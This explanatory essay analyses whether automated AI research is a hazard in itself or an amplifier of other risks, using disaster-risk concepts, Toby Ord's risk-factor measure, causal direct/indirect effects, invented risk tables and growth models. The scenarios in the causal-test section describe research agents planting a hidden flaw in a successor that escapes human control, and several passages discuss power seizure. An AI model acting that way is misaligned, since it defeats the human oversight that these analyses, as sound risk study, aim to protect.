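# Is automated AI research a hazard in itself or a factor that raises other risks?

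## What are hazards, risk factors and automated AI research?

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that produces new AI systems. In the 1960s, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote about machines that design better machines. Since 2025, a few companies, especially Anthropic (maker of the Claude models) and OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), have used their own models to do most of the programming for the next ones and a growing share of the experiments.

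Researchers and policymakers disagree about what kind of danger automated AI research poses, if any. The terms they use come from disaster studies and from existential-risk studies, the field concerned with events that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.

### Hazards and risk factors

The United Nations' *Global Assessment Report on Disaster Risk Reduction 2015* (UNISDR, 2015) treats disaster risk as a function of hazard, exposure and vulnerability. PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk* defines a hazard as a process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause death, injury, damage or disruption. Exposure is the presence of people, houses and other assets in places the hazard can reach. Vulnerability is whatever makes those people and assets more susceptible to the hazard.

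A flooding river is a hazard. A family living on the flood plain is exposed to it, and is also vulnerable if their house has thin walls and no upper floor. A disaster requires hazard, exposure and vulnerability together. The same flood in an empty valley would harm nobody, and a solid house on stilts may survive it with little damage.

A harm pathway is the series of steps that leads from a hazard to a loss. For a flood, the steps might be heavy rain upstream, a river over its banks, water in the house, and a family asleep with no warning. For an engineered pathogen, they would be design, production, release and spread. Laying out the steps is useful because people can try to interrupt the pathway at any of them.

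Some of what determines the toll is neither the water nor the house. PreventionWeb counts poor urban planning among the drivers of disaster risk, for instance. If a town paves over the ground that used to soak up rain, floods get higher, although the paving itself has never drowned anyone. Existential-risk scholars use the term risk factor for anything that raises the probability of a catastrophe, and security factor for anything that lowers it, as a flood siren does for the family on the plain. (The philosopher Toby Ord gave risk factors a formal treatment in his 2020 book *The Precipice*.)

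A risk factor can also be a hazard. Suppose there is an old dam above the town. If its operators release water at the wrong moment in a storm, they make the river's flood worse. This effect on risk is indirect, because it worsens a hazard that already existed. But the dam could also burst on a dry day, which would be a direct effect. An "amplifier" is a risk factor that has only indirect effects, like the paving. Much of the argument about automated AI research is over whether it is only an amplifier, like the paving, or also a hazard in itself, like the dam.

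PreventionWeb's definition of a hazard does not settle this, because it covers any human activity that "may cause" harm. Read loosely, that includes the paving too. The argument is meaningful only if we read "hazard" more narrowly, to mean something that can cause harm by a route of its own.

### What AI research consists of

*When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 expert workshop held by CSET, a Georgetown University think tank, defines AI R&D as the scientific and engineering work that improves the capabilities of AI systems. Most of that work now goes into models, which are programs that gain their abilities through training. During training, a computer adjusts a very large set of numbers inside the program until it does well on many examples.

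An improvement usually begins as an idea, such as a better supply of practice problems in mathematics. Somebody writes the code, tries the idea on a small model and reads the results. If the idea works, the team builds the change into a full-scale training run, which can take three months or more. The team then runs evaluations, which test what the finished model can do and how it behaves, and decides whether to release it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) divides the cycle more finely, using six phases from the research organisation Epoch AI: decide what to work on, design the study, build the code and datasets, run the experiments, analyse the results, and communicate them.

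Automation is partial as long as any part of the research cycle still needs human researchers, and full once AI systems can carry out the whole cycle without them. Partial automation covers a wide range. CSET applies the word "automation" to any use of AI that accelerates AI R&D, which includes both a tool that completes a programmer's line of code and an agent (a model that runs programs and works through a task over many steps) left to conduct experiments overnight. Saying that a company "has automated AI research" therefore means little unless we know which phases it has automated and how much people still have to do in them.

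Full automation is a narrower idea. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes a system that could design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, which the company calls recursive self-improvement. Anthropic said that it had not reached this point and that reaching it was not inevitable. In a separate scenario, which Anthropic thought was the more likely next step, AI systems do much of the development while people still choose the research directions and judge the results.

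### Automation without an explosion

Automated AI research is different from an intelligence explosion, though discussions of the first often turn to the second. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use the term "intelligence explosion" for an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. They describe a loop in which AI systems enlarge the research workforce, which produces better AI systems, which enlarge the workforce again. Software improvements can be used in the research almost immediately, so this loop could run much faster than one that has to wait for new chip factories.

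Progress may not keep accelerating even if AI systems do all the research. Each advance adds to the AI workforce, but the next advance is harder to find because the easy ones have already been made. The balance between these two effects is called the returns to research effort, or r. Progress speeds up for as long as r is above 1, continues at the same pace if r is exactly 1, and slows if r is below 1. A company could therefore automate its entire research cycle without causing an intelligence explosion if r is below 1.

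Other factors could also slow an acceleration. Experiments need computing hardware ("compute"), some tasks may be hard to automate, and long training runs take time. Chan and colleagues found the evidence on these factors mixed and in places indirect. They judged that the productivity gains from automation were not yet high enough to set off an explosion, though they thought newer systems were probably getting close. CSET reports that experts disagree about how likely a dramatic acceleration is, and that some regard AI in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

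Partial automation can also speed up work only so much, a limit that computer engineers call Amdahl's law. If AI systems did 90% of the work instantly and people did the other 10% at their old speed, the whole job would go only ten times faster. Anthropic has already met a version of this limit, when human review became a bottleneck after Claude began producing more code.

### How far automation has gone

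Nearly all the figures come from the developers, who choose what to count and how. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper for the research institute RAND, that the leading companies do not systematically report what share of their research they have automated.

The highest figures are for code. Before Anthropic released its programming agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that the company merged into its working codebase. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80%. The newest figure, from Anthropic's filing for a stock-market listing, is more than 90% of contributions to the codebase in September 2026, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*.

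The step from 80% to 90% may be smaller than it looks. The May figure covers lines of code merged to production. Anthropic did not define "contribution" in the filing, as Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) noted, and its leaders were already estimating 90% or more by June for a looser count that included scripts and experimental code. Anthropic also warned investors that third parties had not verified several of its operating metrics. The figure also serves as advertising, because Anthropic sells Claude Code.

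Even an accurate figure for AI's share of code would be a poor guide to the pace of research. Anthropic told investors that its engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In June, when it reported an eightfold rise, it had cautioned that line counts almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast.

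Who runs a task is a better measure of automation than who types the code. Anthropic said in September 2026 that the share of its AI R&D work that Claude "leads" had risen from 1% in March to 26% in August. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026) explains that "leads" means Claude can complete most of a task from start to finish on a high-level instruction, while a person supervises. On more than 90% of the work, including that 26%, Claude does at least large chunks under close human direction. Anthropic added that Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of the work the company had measured.

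On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that works under human direction on clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary, and some of them suggest more limited automation. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks at which agents succeeded over the preceding six months involved at least one human intervention, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

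Counts of agent hours need similar care. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, which summarised a company study, reports that by August individual Anthropic employees' interactive agents were working six times as many hours as the people directing them. It also reports that agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input, so human attention has become the scarce resource.

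People still mostly choose what to research. In an AI safety project that Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents designed every experiment, but humans had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric. Anthropic has also tried to measure models' judgement within a project. It took 129 moments from real sessions when a researcher took an unhelpful detour, gave models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how each session turned out, preferred the suggestion of the best model (Mythos Preview, in April) to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. But on another 127 moments, when the researcher's next move was already strong, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

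This fits what Sarma and colleagues concluded in October 2026, that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor. Automation is therefore partial. It is extensive in programming but still limited in deciding what is worth doing. Anthropic is unsure whether today's methods can close that gap, though it suspects that research judgement may be another ability that models lack for a while and then acquire.

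### Two views of the danger

On the amplifier view, automated AI research can lead to catastrophe only by raising the risks from weapons, cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI, which it does mainly by speeding up AI progress. On the hazard view, the research process can itself lead to catastrophe, mainly because people lose oversight of the work that produces increasingly capable systems.

Loss of control, meaning AI systems acting outside human direction in ways that people cannot readily correct, is difficult to classify. People who see automated AI research as an amplifier of other risks will list loss of control as a separate hazard that faster research brings closer, while those who see the research as a hazard in itself will answer that the research process produces the uncontrolled system, so separating the two is artificial.

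Chan and colleagues describe both mechanisms. If capabilities grow faster, society has less time to build defences. If people take less part in the research, they lose the opportunities and expertise they need to find its faults. Either could happen without the other. A company might double its pace while its staff still read and understood every important change. At another company, a shortage of compute might limit the pace while staff approved code that none of them had read. Evidence of acceleration would therefore mainly support the amplifier view, and evidence of failing oversight would mainly support the hazard view.

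Which view is right matters in practice for a regulator. If automated AI research is an amplifier, much of the protection can come from rules about the hazards it amplifies, such as controls on the synthesis of dangerous pathogens. The regulator then mostly needs AI companies to warn it when progress is outrunning those defences. That suggests a rate-of-progress threshold, a trigger that depends on how much faster AI capabilities are improving than a baseline trend. If the research is itself a hazard, the more natural trigger is an expected-harm threshold, which depends on the estimated probability and size of a defined harm. Duties would then apply to the research itself, covering who reviews it, what the agents can access, and who can stop them.

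Rules of the latter kind would also have to apply earlier than most product regulation does, because automated research takes place during internal deployment, when a developer uses a model inside the company before or without releasing it publicly. Chan and colleagues warn that substantial automation could happen there without anyone outside the company seeing it.

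## How do existential-risk scholars tell a risk factor from a direct risk?

People who study existential risk usually specialise by cause, such as asteroids, pandemics or AI. A war between major powers fits badly into these categories because it may not end civilisation by itself but could make several of the other catastrophes more likely. Toby Ord set out the idea of an existential risk factor for such cases in chapter 6 of *The Precipice*.

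### Ord's measure

Ord borrowed the idea of a risk factor from global health, where he had worked. Researchers in that field divide the world's ill health by disease, with one figure for cancer, another for heart attacks and so on. They also estimate how much ill health would disappear if nobody smoked. Because smoking contributes to several diseases, this estimate overlaps with the figures for those diseases, but they all use the same units, so people can compare them directly.

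Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the clearest case, but a collapse from which civilisation never recovered or a permanent worldwide dictatorship would also count.

To measure a factor, Ord compares the probability of catastrophe at three levels of it: the minimum, the present level and the maximum. Write X for an existential catastrophe within some period, such as the next hundred years, and Pr(X | level) for its probability when the factor is at a given level. Two differences then matter:

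- Pr(X | present) − Pr(X | minimum) is the risk that would go away if people eliminated the factor.
- Pr(X | maximum) − Pr(X | present) is the risk they would add by letting the factor get as bad as it could.

Eliminating a risk factor and keeping it from growing can have very different benefits. If the probability of catastrophe is 14% with the factor at its minimum, 15% at its current level and 25% at its maximum, eliminating the factor would lower the probability by one percentage point, while keeping it from growing could prevent an increase of ten. A security factor has the opposite effect, so the probability of catastrophe falls as the factor rises.

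Ord's main example of a risk factor is great-power war. In *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor*, the blogger poppinfresh (2022) defines great powers as countries with global interests and the military strength to defend them against rivals. Ord told the interviewer Andy Fitch that war between such countries was the background to the development of the atomic bomb, and that friction between them drove the Cold War nuclear build-up. He thought ruling out great-power war for the coming century might remove a tenth of all existential risk.

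In a podcast interview by Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, Ord put the total risk for the century at about one in six. If great-power war accounts for a tenth of that, it contributes roughly 1.7 percentage points. But he put the risk from nuclear war, the most obvious way for a great-power war to end civilisation directly, at only about one in 1,000, or 0.1 points. If these estimates are even roughly right, most of great-power war's contribution must come through other hazards. Presumably these are the two largest in his total, engineered pandemics (one in 30) and AI systems whose goals conflict with ours (one in 10).

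Ord treats climate change as both a direct risk and a risk factor. He put the direct risk at about one in 1,000, but told Fitch that climate change mattered more as a risk factor, because a century of quarrelling over who should do what would leave countries less able to handle anything else. Ord has since written that extreme warming looks less likely, which lowers the direct risk. One reason is that the UN's climate panel narrowed its estimate of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide.

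Ord does not treat "risk factor" and "direct risk" as mutually exclusive labels, and his formula could not separate them. It measures how much something raises the probability of catastrophe, but not whether it does so directly or by raising other risks. A large asteroid on course for Earth therefore qualifies as a risk factor, because catastrophe is more likely in a world with the asteroid than in one without it.

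### Where a factor does its work

*Defence in depth against human extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) traces the route to extinction in three stages. A catastrophe has to begin, then grow to a global scale, and then kill everyone, including people in remote places. The corresponding defences are prevention, which stops catastrophes from starting, response, which keeps them from spreading, and resilience, which helps some people survive one that has already become global.

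The probability of extinction is the product of the probabilities of the three stages, each given that the previous one has happened. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dangerous engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of getting out, then a 20% chance of spreading worldwide, then a 5% chance of killing everyone. The probability of extinction is then 0.1%. A factor that doubled the chance of release would raise it to 0.2%. If the same factor also doubled the chance of global spread, perhaps by leaving less time to make a vaccine, the probability would be 0.4%. A factor that affects several stages can therefore raise the risk much more than its effect on any one of them would suggest.

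As a rough test, a risk factor acts only by changing the stages of some other hazard, whereas a direct risk has its own way of starting.

In *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, a chapter first published in 2018, Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024) instead define existential risk as the product of hazard, vulnerability and exposure, three concepts from disaster studies. They criticise the field for concentrating on existential hazards, meaning events that would be enough on their own to wipe out humanity. The worst outcome doesn't require such an event, because a fragile society might also collapse slowly after shocks that a sturdier one would have survived.

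Liu and colleagues sort vulnerabilities by how they arise. Some are part of being human, such as our need for food and air. Others result from inaction (there is no working defence against large asteroids), carelessness (the same security flaw exists in computer chips all over the world) or deliberate choice. For example, a state that keeps its nuclear missiles ready to launch on warning of an attack knowingly accepts a higher chance of accidental war in return for stronger deterrence. The classification is mostly useful for identifying what law and policy could change, and is little help in estimating how large any of these vulnerabilities are.

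The chapter shows that an amplifier can raise a risk without changing the hazard itself. It might make a pathogen more dangerous, but it could also weaken the hospitals instead. One of the chapter's examples is AI-enhanced surveillance, which would not require a superintelligent machine. Such surveillance might help to stop someone from engineering a pandemic. It could also help a totalitarian government find its opponents, and it could reveal the positions of nuclear forces whose owners had relied on hiding them.

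Vulnerability hardly matters for a few hazards. Liu and colleagues give the example of a physics experiment that goes wrong and makes our region of space uninhabitable. Most hazards depend more on vulnerability. The newsletter article *What could go wrong?* describes a 2023 report for the UN's disaster-reduction office on "hazards with escalation potential", which could lead to global catastrophe when they combine with corresponding vulnerabilities and exposures.

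It makes sense to read "a route of its own" as meaning that a hazard starts a pathway to harm that is not already on the list under another name. If a hazard had to cause a catastrophe unaided, very few things would qualify, and most pandemics would not.

### Objections to Ord's scheme

Ord's numbers are the easiest part of his account to criticise. Astronomers can count large asteroids and plot their orbits, but nobody has a record of great-power wars that ended civilisation. Ord agrees that his overall estimates are subjective and meant only as orders of magnitude. He thought leaving them out would have been almost irresponsible, because a reader told only that a risk is "serious" cannot tell whether that means one in a million or something much higher. This is a fair defence of his table of risks, but it works less well for risk factors, where the result is the difference between two guesses,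 one of them about a hypothetical world. Some errors will cancel because they affect both guesses equally, but there is no reason to expect all of them to.

The "present level" of a factor is also hard to define, and Ord told Wiblin and colleagues the same about "business as usual". His one-in-six estimate of total existential risk assumes that people will respond to the dangers as they become obvious. If humanity mostly kept ignoring them, he would put the risk at one in three, so the choice of baseline alone doubles the estimate.

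Defining the present level of a risk factor is a serious difficulty for automated AI research, because the level keeps changing. "Present" could mean today's partial automation, frozen for a century, or the course developers are already on, which probably leads to much more automation. If the level is frozen, the present contribution to risk may be small, with nearly all the danger lying between the present level and the maximum. The baseline already includes much of that danger if "present" means the current course. Both readings are valid, but two analysts who choose differently will disagree about the size of the factor even if they agree about everything else.

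It is also harder than it seems to say what setting a factor to its minimum means. A century without great-power war would probably also have unusually good international cooperation, which would lower the risk from pandemics and AI whether or not it prevented any wars. If we just compare peaceful centuries with warlike ones, we blame war for harm that comes from poor cooperation. Ord's verbal question (what would happen if we eliminated great-power war?) avoids this error because it is about an intervention, not a comparison. But the analyst then has to specify the intervention, because a world that gave up automated AI research under an enforced treaty would differ in many ways from one in which the technology had never worked.

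The contributions of different factors also don't add up to 100%. If a catastrophe happens only when a war and an engineered pathogen coincide, removing either would prevent it, so each counts as contributing all of the risk. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, warns about this kind of double counting when several harms interact. The best reply is that Ord's figures correctly measure what we would gain by removing a factor, even when they overlap, and are unsuitable only for dividing blame among factors.

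Other critics object to how the catastrophe in the formula is defined. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp argue that defining existential risk by the loss of value ties the whole field to one group's idea of what is valuable. Ord's arithmetic still works with a different definition, since X could stand for the death of a tenth of the world's population, or any other outcome that people can agree is terrible.

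The choice of definition may change the answer. Something that made a billion deaths more likely without affecting the chance of extinction would be a risk factor under one definition but not the other. Comparing probabilities alone works only if the outcomes are about equally bad. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Total existential risk* explicitly assumes they are, on the ground that existential catastrophes differ mainly in how likely they are. A regulator that also counted smaller disasters would have to weight each by its severity.

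### A test for a direct effect

None of these replies helps decide between the amplifier view and the hazard view, because Ord's measure covers only a factor's total effect. Causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect, has a way to divide that total.

The contraceptive pill is a standard example of how direct and indirect effects differ. The pill directly raises a woman's risk of a blood clot by a small amount. Pregnancy also raises that risk, so the pill indirectly lowers it by preventing pregnancy. If we simply compare women who take the pill with women who don't, we mix the two effects, and the pill may look safer than it is. To measure the direct effect, we have to compare women who are alike as far as pregnancy is concerned.

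In our case, automation corresponds to the pill and the other hazards correspond to pregnancy. R(no, old) is the total risk without automated AI research, and with the other hazards at the levels they would then have. R(yes, new) is the total risk with automation, after it has changed the levels of the other hazards. R(yes, old) is the useful mixed case, in which automation goes ahead but the other hazards stay at their old levels.

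- Direct effect = R(yes, old) − R(no, old)
- Indirect effect = R(yes, new) − R(yes, old)

The total effect of automated AI research on risk is the sum of its direct effect and its effect through other risks. One can separate the two by imagining that developers automate their research, but pathogens become no easier to make and hackers no better equipped than they would have been without automation. If the total risk is the same as before, automation only amplifies other risks. Any added risk comes from automation itself.

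Nobody can run this test as an experiment, but we can apply it to particular scenarios. Suppose a criminal group gets help with a pathogen from an AI model that automated research produced two years early. If we hold the pandemic risk at its old level, this scenario no longer occurs, so the effect of automated research is indirect.

Suppose that research agents leave a hidden flaw in their successor, nobody checks their work, and the successor escapes human control. If the only other hazards on the list are pandemics and cyberattacks, this scenario can still happen with those hazards held at their old levels, so the effect is direct. If the list also includes loss of control, the test is ambiguous, because holding loss of control at its old level means assuming that the scenario never happens.

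### An invented example

Some made-up numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that three hazards could each cause a catastrophe over some period, and that automating AI research raises the risk from all three and could also cause a catastrophe directly.

| Hazard | Without automation | With automation |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | 3% | 4% |
| Cyberattack | 1% | 1.5% |
| Loss of control | 5% | 8% |
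| Automation's own route | 0% | 2% |
| **Total, if independent** | **8.8%** | **14.7%** |

The totals assume that the risks are independent, meaning that whether one catastrophe would occur doesn't affect the chance of another. The chance of escaping all of them is then the product of the chances of escaping each. Without automation, that chance is 0.97 × 0.99 × 0.95, or about 0.912, which leaves a risk of 8.8%. Raising the three existing hazards lowers it to 0.96 × 0.985 × 0.92, or about 0.870, for a risk of 13.0%. Including the new route multiplies the chance of escape by 0.98, which brings the risk to 14.7%.

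Automation has therefore added about 6.0 percentage points of risk. About 4.2 of these come from its effect on the other hazards, whose risk rises from 8.8% to 13.0%, and about 1.7 come from automation directly (the parts fall slightly short of 6.0 because of rounding). On this accounting, automation is mostly a risk factor and partly a direct risk.

Strictly, the test adds the new route first, while the other hazards are still at their old levels. This gives a direct effect of 1.8 points and an indirect effect of 4.1. The small discrepancy arises because, in some futures, either of two catastrophes would have been enough, and we attribute the outcome to whichever we count first. The order hardly matters with risks this low, but it would matter more if the individual risks were 30% or 40%.

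Suppose a second analyst looks at the same world and objects to the third row. She thinks loss of control became more likely because automated research produced systems that nobody had properly checked, so she attributes the increase to automation. She leaves ordinary loss of control at 5% and moves the increase into automation's own route, which grows from 2% to about 5.1%. Only the increases in pandemic and cyber risk still count as indirect. They raise the total from 8.8% to 10.2%, or 1.4 points, and the other 4.6 points now count as direct.

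The first analyst would say that about 70% of the added risk is indirect, and the second would say less than a quarter. They agree on the total, 14.7%, and on every step leading to each catastrophe, but they would put some of the catastrophes in different rows of the table.

The independence assumption is probably false, and it affects the total. If the risks overlap as much as possible, because a reckless world is exposed to all of them and a careful one to hardly any, the total is just the largest single risk, which rises from 5% to 8%. If the catastrophes never coincide, the risks add up, and the total rises from 9% to 15.5%. In the overlapping case, automation's own route adds nothing to the total, since it leads to catastrophe only in futures where another risk would have done so anyway. The test would then find no direct effect even though the route exists, so the absence of a direct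 effect does not rule out a hazard, though its presence is good evidence of one.

### Choosing the list

Risks are also hard to list separately when they interact. Bales describes a "polycrisis" in which AI contributes to cyberattacks, disinformation, unemployment and other harms, which together do far more damage than they would have done separately. For example, a cyberattack might shut hospitals during an epidemic. If neither event would have been catastrophic alone, the catastrophe doesn't belong under either cyberattacks or pandemics. Bales claims only that a polycrisis is plausible enough to investigate. He assumes a pace of change that people can still follow, so his argument does not depend on an intelligence explosion.

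He also accepts that any list of harms is partly a matter of convenience. Some lists are still better than others. We could divide the harm from disinformation into what people spread on Mondays and what they spread on Tuesdays, but nobody would find this useful. One reason to give a risk its own row is that people could reduce it without dealing with the others. For example, a rule on who must review the work of research agents might prevent some losses of control while doing nothing about a system that escapes because of how a customer uses it.

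By that standard, both analysts classified the third row too quickly, because faster progress and lost oversight could each make loss of control more likely. Any increase from speed is indirect, and any increase from lost oversight is direct. If speed raised the risk of losing control from 5% to 7%, and lost oversight raised it from 7% to 8%, about 3.3 of the 6.0 added points would be indirect and 2.7 direct. This division depends on the factual question of why control fails, which the original dispute over the third row did not.

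## How would automating AI research raise other risks, and by how much?

The view that automating AI research would amplify other risks is mainly a claim about relative speed. Ord (2026) writes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that automation would probably speed up the processes that create risk more than those that reduce it. The slower processes he lists include safety research, deliberation inside AI companies, and society's ability to understand what is happening and respond.

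### Dangers that arrive sooner

Chan and colleagues write that an intelligence explosion could bring forward several risks, including biological attacks, cyberattacks, disruption of the labour market and loss of control. Governments would have less time to avoid a danger, for instance by agreeing to delay or forgo a particular capability, and everyone would have less time to adapt to any dangers that were not avoided.

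Bringing a danger forward does not by itself make a catastrophe more likely. Suppose a model that can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus arrives in 2029 instead of 2032. If the vaccines and other measures that would contain the virus also arrive three years early, the world faces the same danger with the same protection. The risk rises for this decade but hardly changes for the century. The amplifier view therefore also depends on defences moving forward by less than the dangers do.

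Biology is the best case for that claim. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies itself and spreads unaided, while people have to manufacture, distribute and administer a vaccine. Chan and colleagues add that the order of discoveries could make things worse, for example if models became skilled in biology before anyone had good safeguards against misuse.

Computer security is different because attack and defence are both largely digital. An AI system that can find a software flaw for an attacker can also find it for the software's owner, so the two sides might keep pace. Defenders may still be slower, because people in an organisation usually have to test a fix and agree on when to install it.

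Ord also raises a problem with larger jumps in capability between models. Society learns partly from the harm that moderately capable systems do. For example, a clumsy attack aided by a mediocre model might frighten governments into taking better precautions. If each new model is a much larger advance on the last, such attacks may never happen, and the first serious incident could involve a system that is already very capable.

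### A race between danger and defence

Faster AI progress can raise other risks by leaving less time to build defences. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that at today's pace experts can see a dangerous capability coming 18 months ahead, perhaps because weaker models already do part of the job. If a defence takes 12 months to build and work begins as soon as the warning comes, it will be ready six months before the capability arrives.

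If AI progress doubles in pace, the capability arrives after nine months. The defence still takes 12, which leaves people exposed for three months. At four times today's pace, the warning shrinks to 4.5 months and the exposure grows to 7.5. More generally, if AI progress runs at *s* times today's pace and defensive work at *d* times its present speed:

exposed months = 12/*d* − 18/*s* (or zero, if the result is negative)

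When AI progress and the defence speed up equally, the defence is always ready first. Exposure begins only when AI progress speeds up more than 1.5 times as much as the defence.

AI would speed up only part of the work on many real defences. Suppose design takes four of the 12 months, and manufacturing and distribution take the other eight. Suppose also that AI accelerates design as much as it accelerates AI research, but does not accelerate manufacturing or distribution.

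| Pace of AI progress | Warning | Exposed, defence at its old speed | Exposed, only design speeds up | Exposed, whole defence speeds up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 18 months | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 times | 9 months | 3 months | 1 month | 0 |
| 4 times | 4.5 months | 7.5 months | 4.5 months | 0 |
| 10 times | 1.8 months | 10.2 months | 6.6 months | 0 |

At ten times today's pace, design takes less than two weeks, but people are still exposed for more than half a year during the work in factories and clinics.

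Exposure to any single danger cannot exceed the 12 months that the defence takes. Going from today's pace to four times that pace therefore adds more exposure (7.5 months) than going from four times to a hundred times (about 4.3 months). On these numbers, much of the damage comes from speed-ups well short of an intelligence explosion.

The example understates the risk because it includes only one danger. Suppose that at today's pace a warning of a new danger comes every 18 months, and that a single agency works on them one at a time. It finishes each defence before the next warning. If the pace doubles, a warning comes every nine months and the agency falls behind. People are then exposed to the first danger for three months, the second for six and the third for nine.

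In another respect it is too pessimistic, because defenders can start work before there is a warning. A government could build spare vaccine factories now, before anyone knows which virus they will be needed for. Each month of head start shortens the exposure by a month, just as a faster defence would.

To turn exposure into a probability, we would also need the chance of an attack in each month without the defence. At 1% a month, three months of exposure would mean a risk of about 3%, and 7.5 months about 7%. The monthly chance is a guess for all of these hazards, so even with an exact forecast of AI progress, we could not say how many percentage points of risk automation adds.

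### Small leads and checks on power

Faster research also changes the balance between competitors. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that openly released models trail the best closed ones by about four months. At ten times today's pace, four months would bring more than three years of progress at the present rate. A rival that stayed four months behind could therefore become much weaker relative to the leader. Ord expects this to make a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

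Chan and colleagues argue that checks on power, whether between states or between branches of one government, work only as long as nobody is vastly more capable than everyone else. A state might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one. Rivals that saw this coming would have a reason to strike or threaten first, so the risk of war could rise before any state gained the advantage. Within a country, people with private access to the strongest AI systems could use them to persuade key decision-makers. In the longer run, a government that had automated its offices would need fewer officials to go along with a seizure of power.

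Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) suggest in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that rapid change could give political elites a temporary surge of power, which they could use to capture institutions permanently. Laws and democratic procedures would lag behind these changes.

Advantages of this kind may not last, because knowledge leaks and competitors copy each other. Better AI could also make the world more stable in areas where it helps the defender more than the attacker. But someone might use even a short-lived advantage to remove the checks on their power.

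War and dictatorship can happen without automated AI research, so it makes sense to list them as separate hazards and to count its effects on them as amplification.

### What AI researchers told interviewers

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. In 18 transcripts they found what they call a "meta risk" concern, that automated AI research amplifies all the other risks from AI. A participant from a non-profit said, "It just speeds up other threat models." In 17 transcripts, participants feared that AI would outpace people's ability to understand or control it, and in six they worried about concentrated power.

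The study by Field and colleagues is better evidence of why people hold these views than of how many do, because its participants were not a random sample. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and the 25 who accepted came from searches for papers on the subject (seven), conference workshops (eight), and professional contacts and other participants' recommendations (ten). Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and five came from other companies and non-profits. People who think the subject is silly are less likely to write about it or spend an hour discussing it. Field and colleagues deliberately included contrarians and claim no consensus among AI researchers.

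The count of 18 is also weaker evidence than it looks. Field read the transcripts and developed the categories alone, so the study has no measure of whether a second reader would have reached the same number. Claude sorted the participants' positions for the charts. The interviewers asked about risks arising from automated research and about ways it might amplify other risks, which introduced the idea of amplification. One transcript could also fall into several categories, so being counted among the 18 did not mean choosing the amplifier view over the hazard view.

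It is unclear how many of the 25 participants in Field and colleagues' study thought the risk was severe. According to the abstract, 20 identified automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, read the study's chart of risk ratings as showing that 14 called it a serious or primary risk. The study's results section says only that "most" participants saw serious risks. The abstract may use a looser standard than the chart, but Field and colleagues do not explain the difference.

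A second figure is also higher in the abstract than in the results. In the abstract, 17 of 25 people expected companies or governments increasingly to reserve advanced coding or research systems for internal use. In the results, half of the 20 people who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep such models internal. For the first figure, a majority saw a serious risk by either count, but 14 is the safer number to quote.

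Of the 25 participants, 18 expressed the concern about amplification and 16 expressed doubts, on technical grounds, about explosive growth, so at least nine must have expressed both. Evidently, people can worry that automated research will make other dangers worse without being convinced that explosive growth is coming.

### How much faster could progress become?

Full automation could greatly increase the labour available for AI research. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the fragments of words that language models read and write). In a test of AI research skills, models produced about 500,000 tokens on tasks lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for an error of a factor of ten in either direction,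 but even 2 million would far exceed the thousands of researchers the leading companies employ. They assume that an AI system with an expert's ability would cost no more to run than today's systems do.

The effect of this labour on progress depends on r, the returns to research effort. Chan and colleagues use a standard equation from the economics of innovation, in which A is the quality of AI software and E is the amount of research labour:

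rate of increase of A = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is below 1, doubling the workforce less than doubles progress, because people duplicate each other's efforts. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

After full automation, AI systems supply the labour, so Chan and colleagues assume that E grows in proportion to A. The percentage growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β). It rises as the software improves if λ is greater than β, which is the same as saying that r, defined as λ/β, is above 1. (Ord uses the letter r for a different combination, 1 + λ − β, but it crosses 1 at the same point.)

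Chan and colleagues take their values from a 2025 analysis by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates of r for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The average λ is 1.40 and the average β is 1.01, a difference of 0.39. Each doubling of software quality therefore multiplies the pace of progress by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long as the last.

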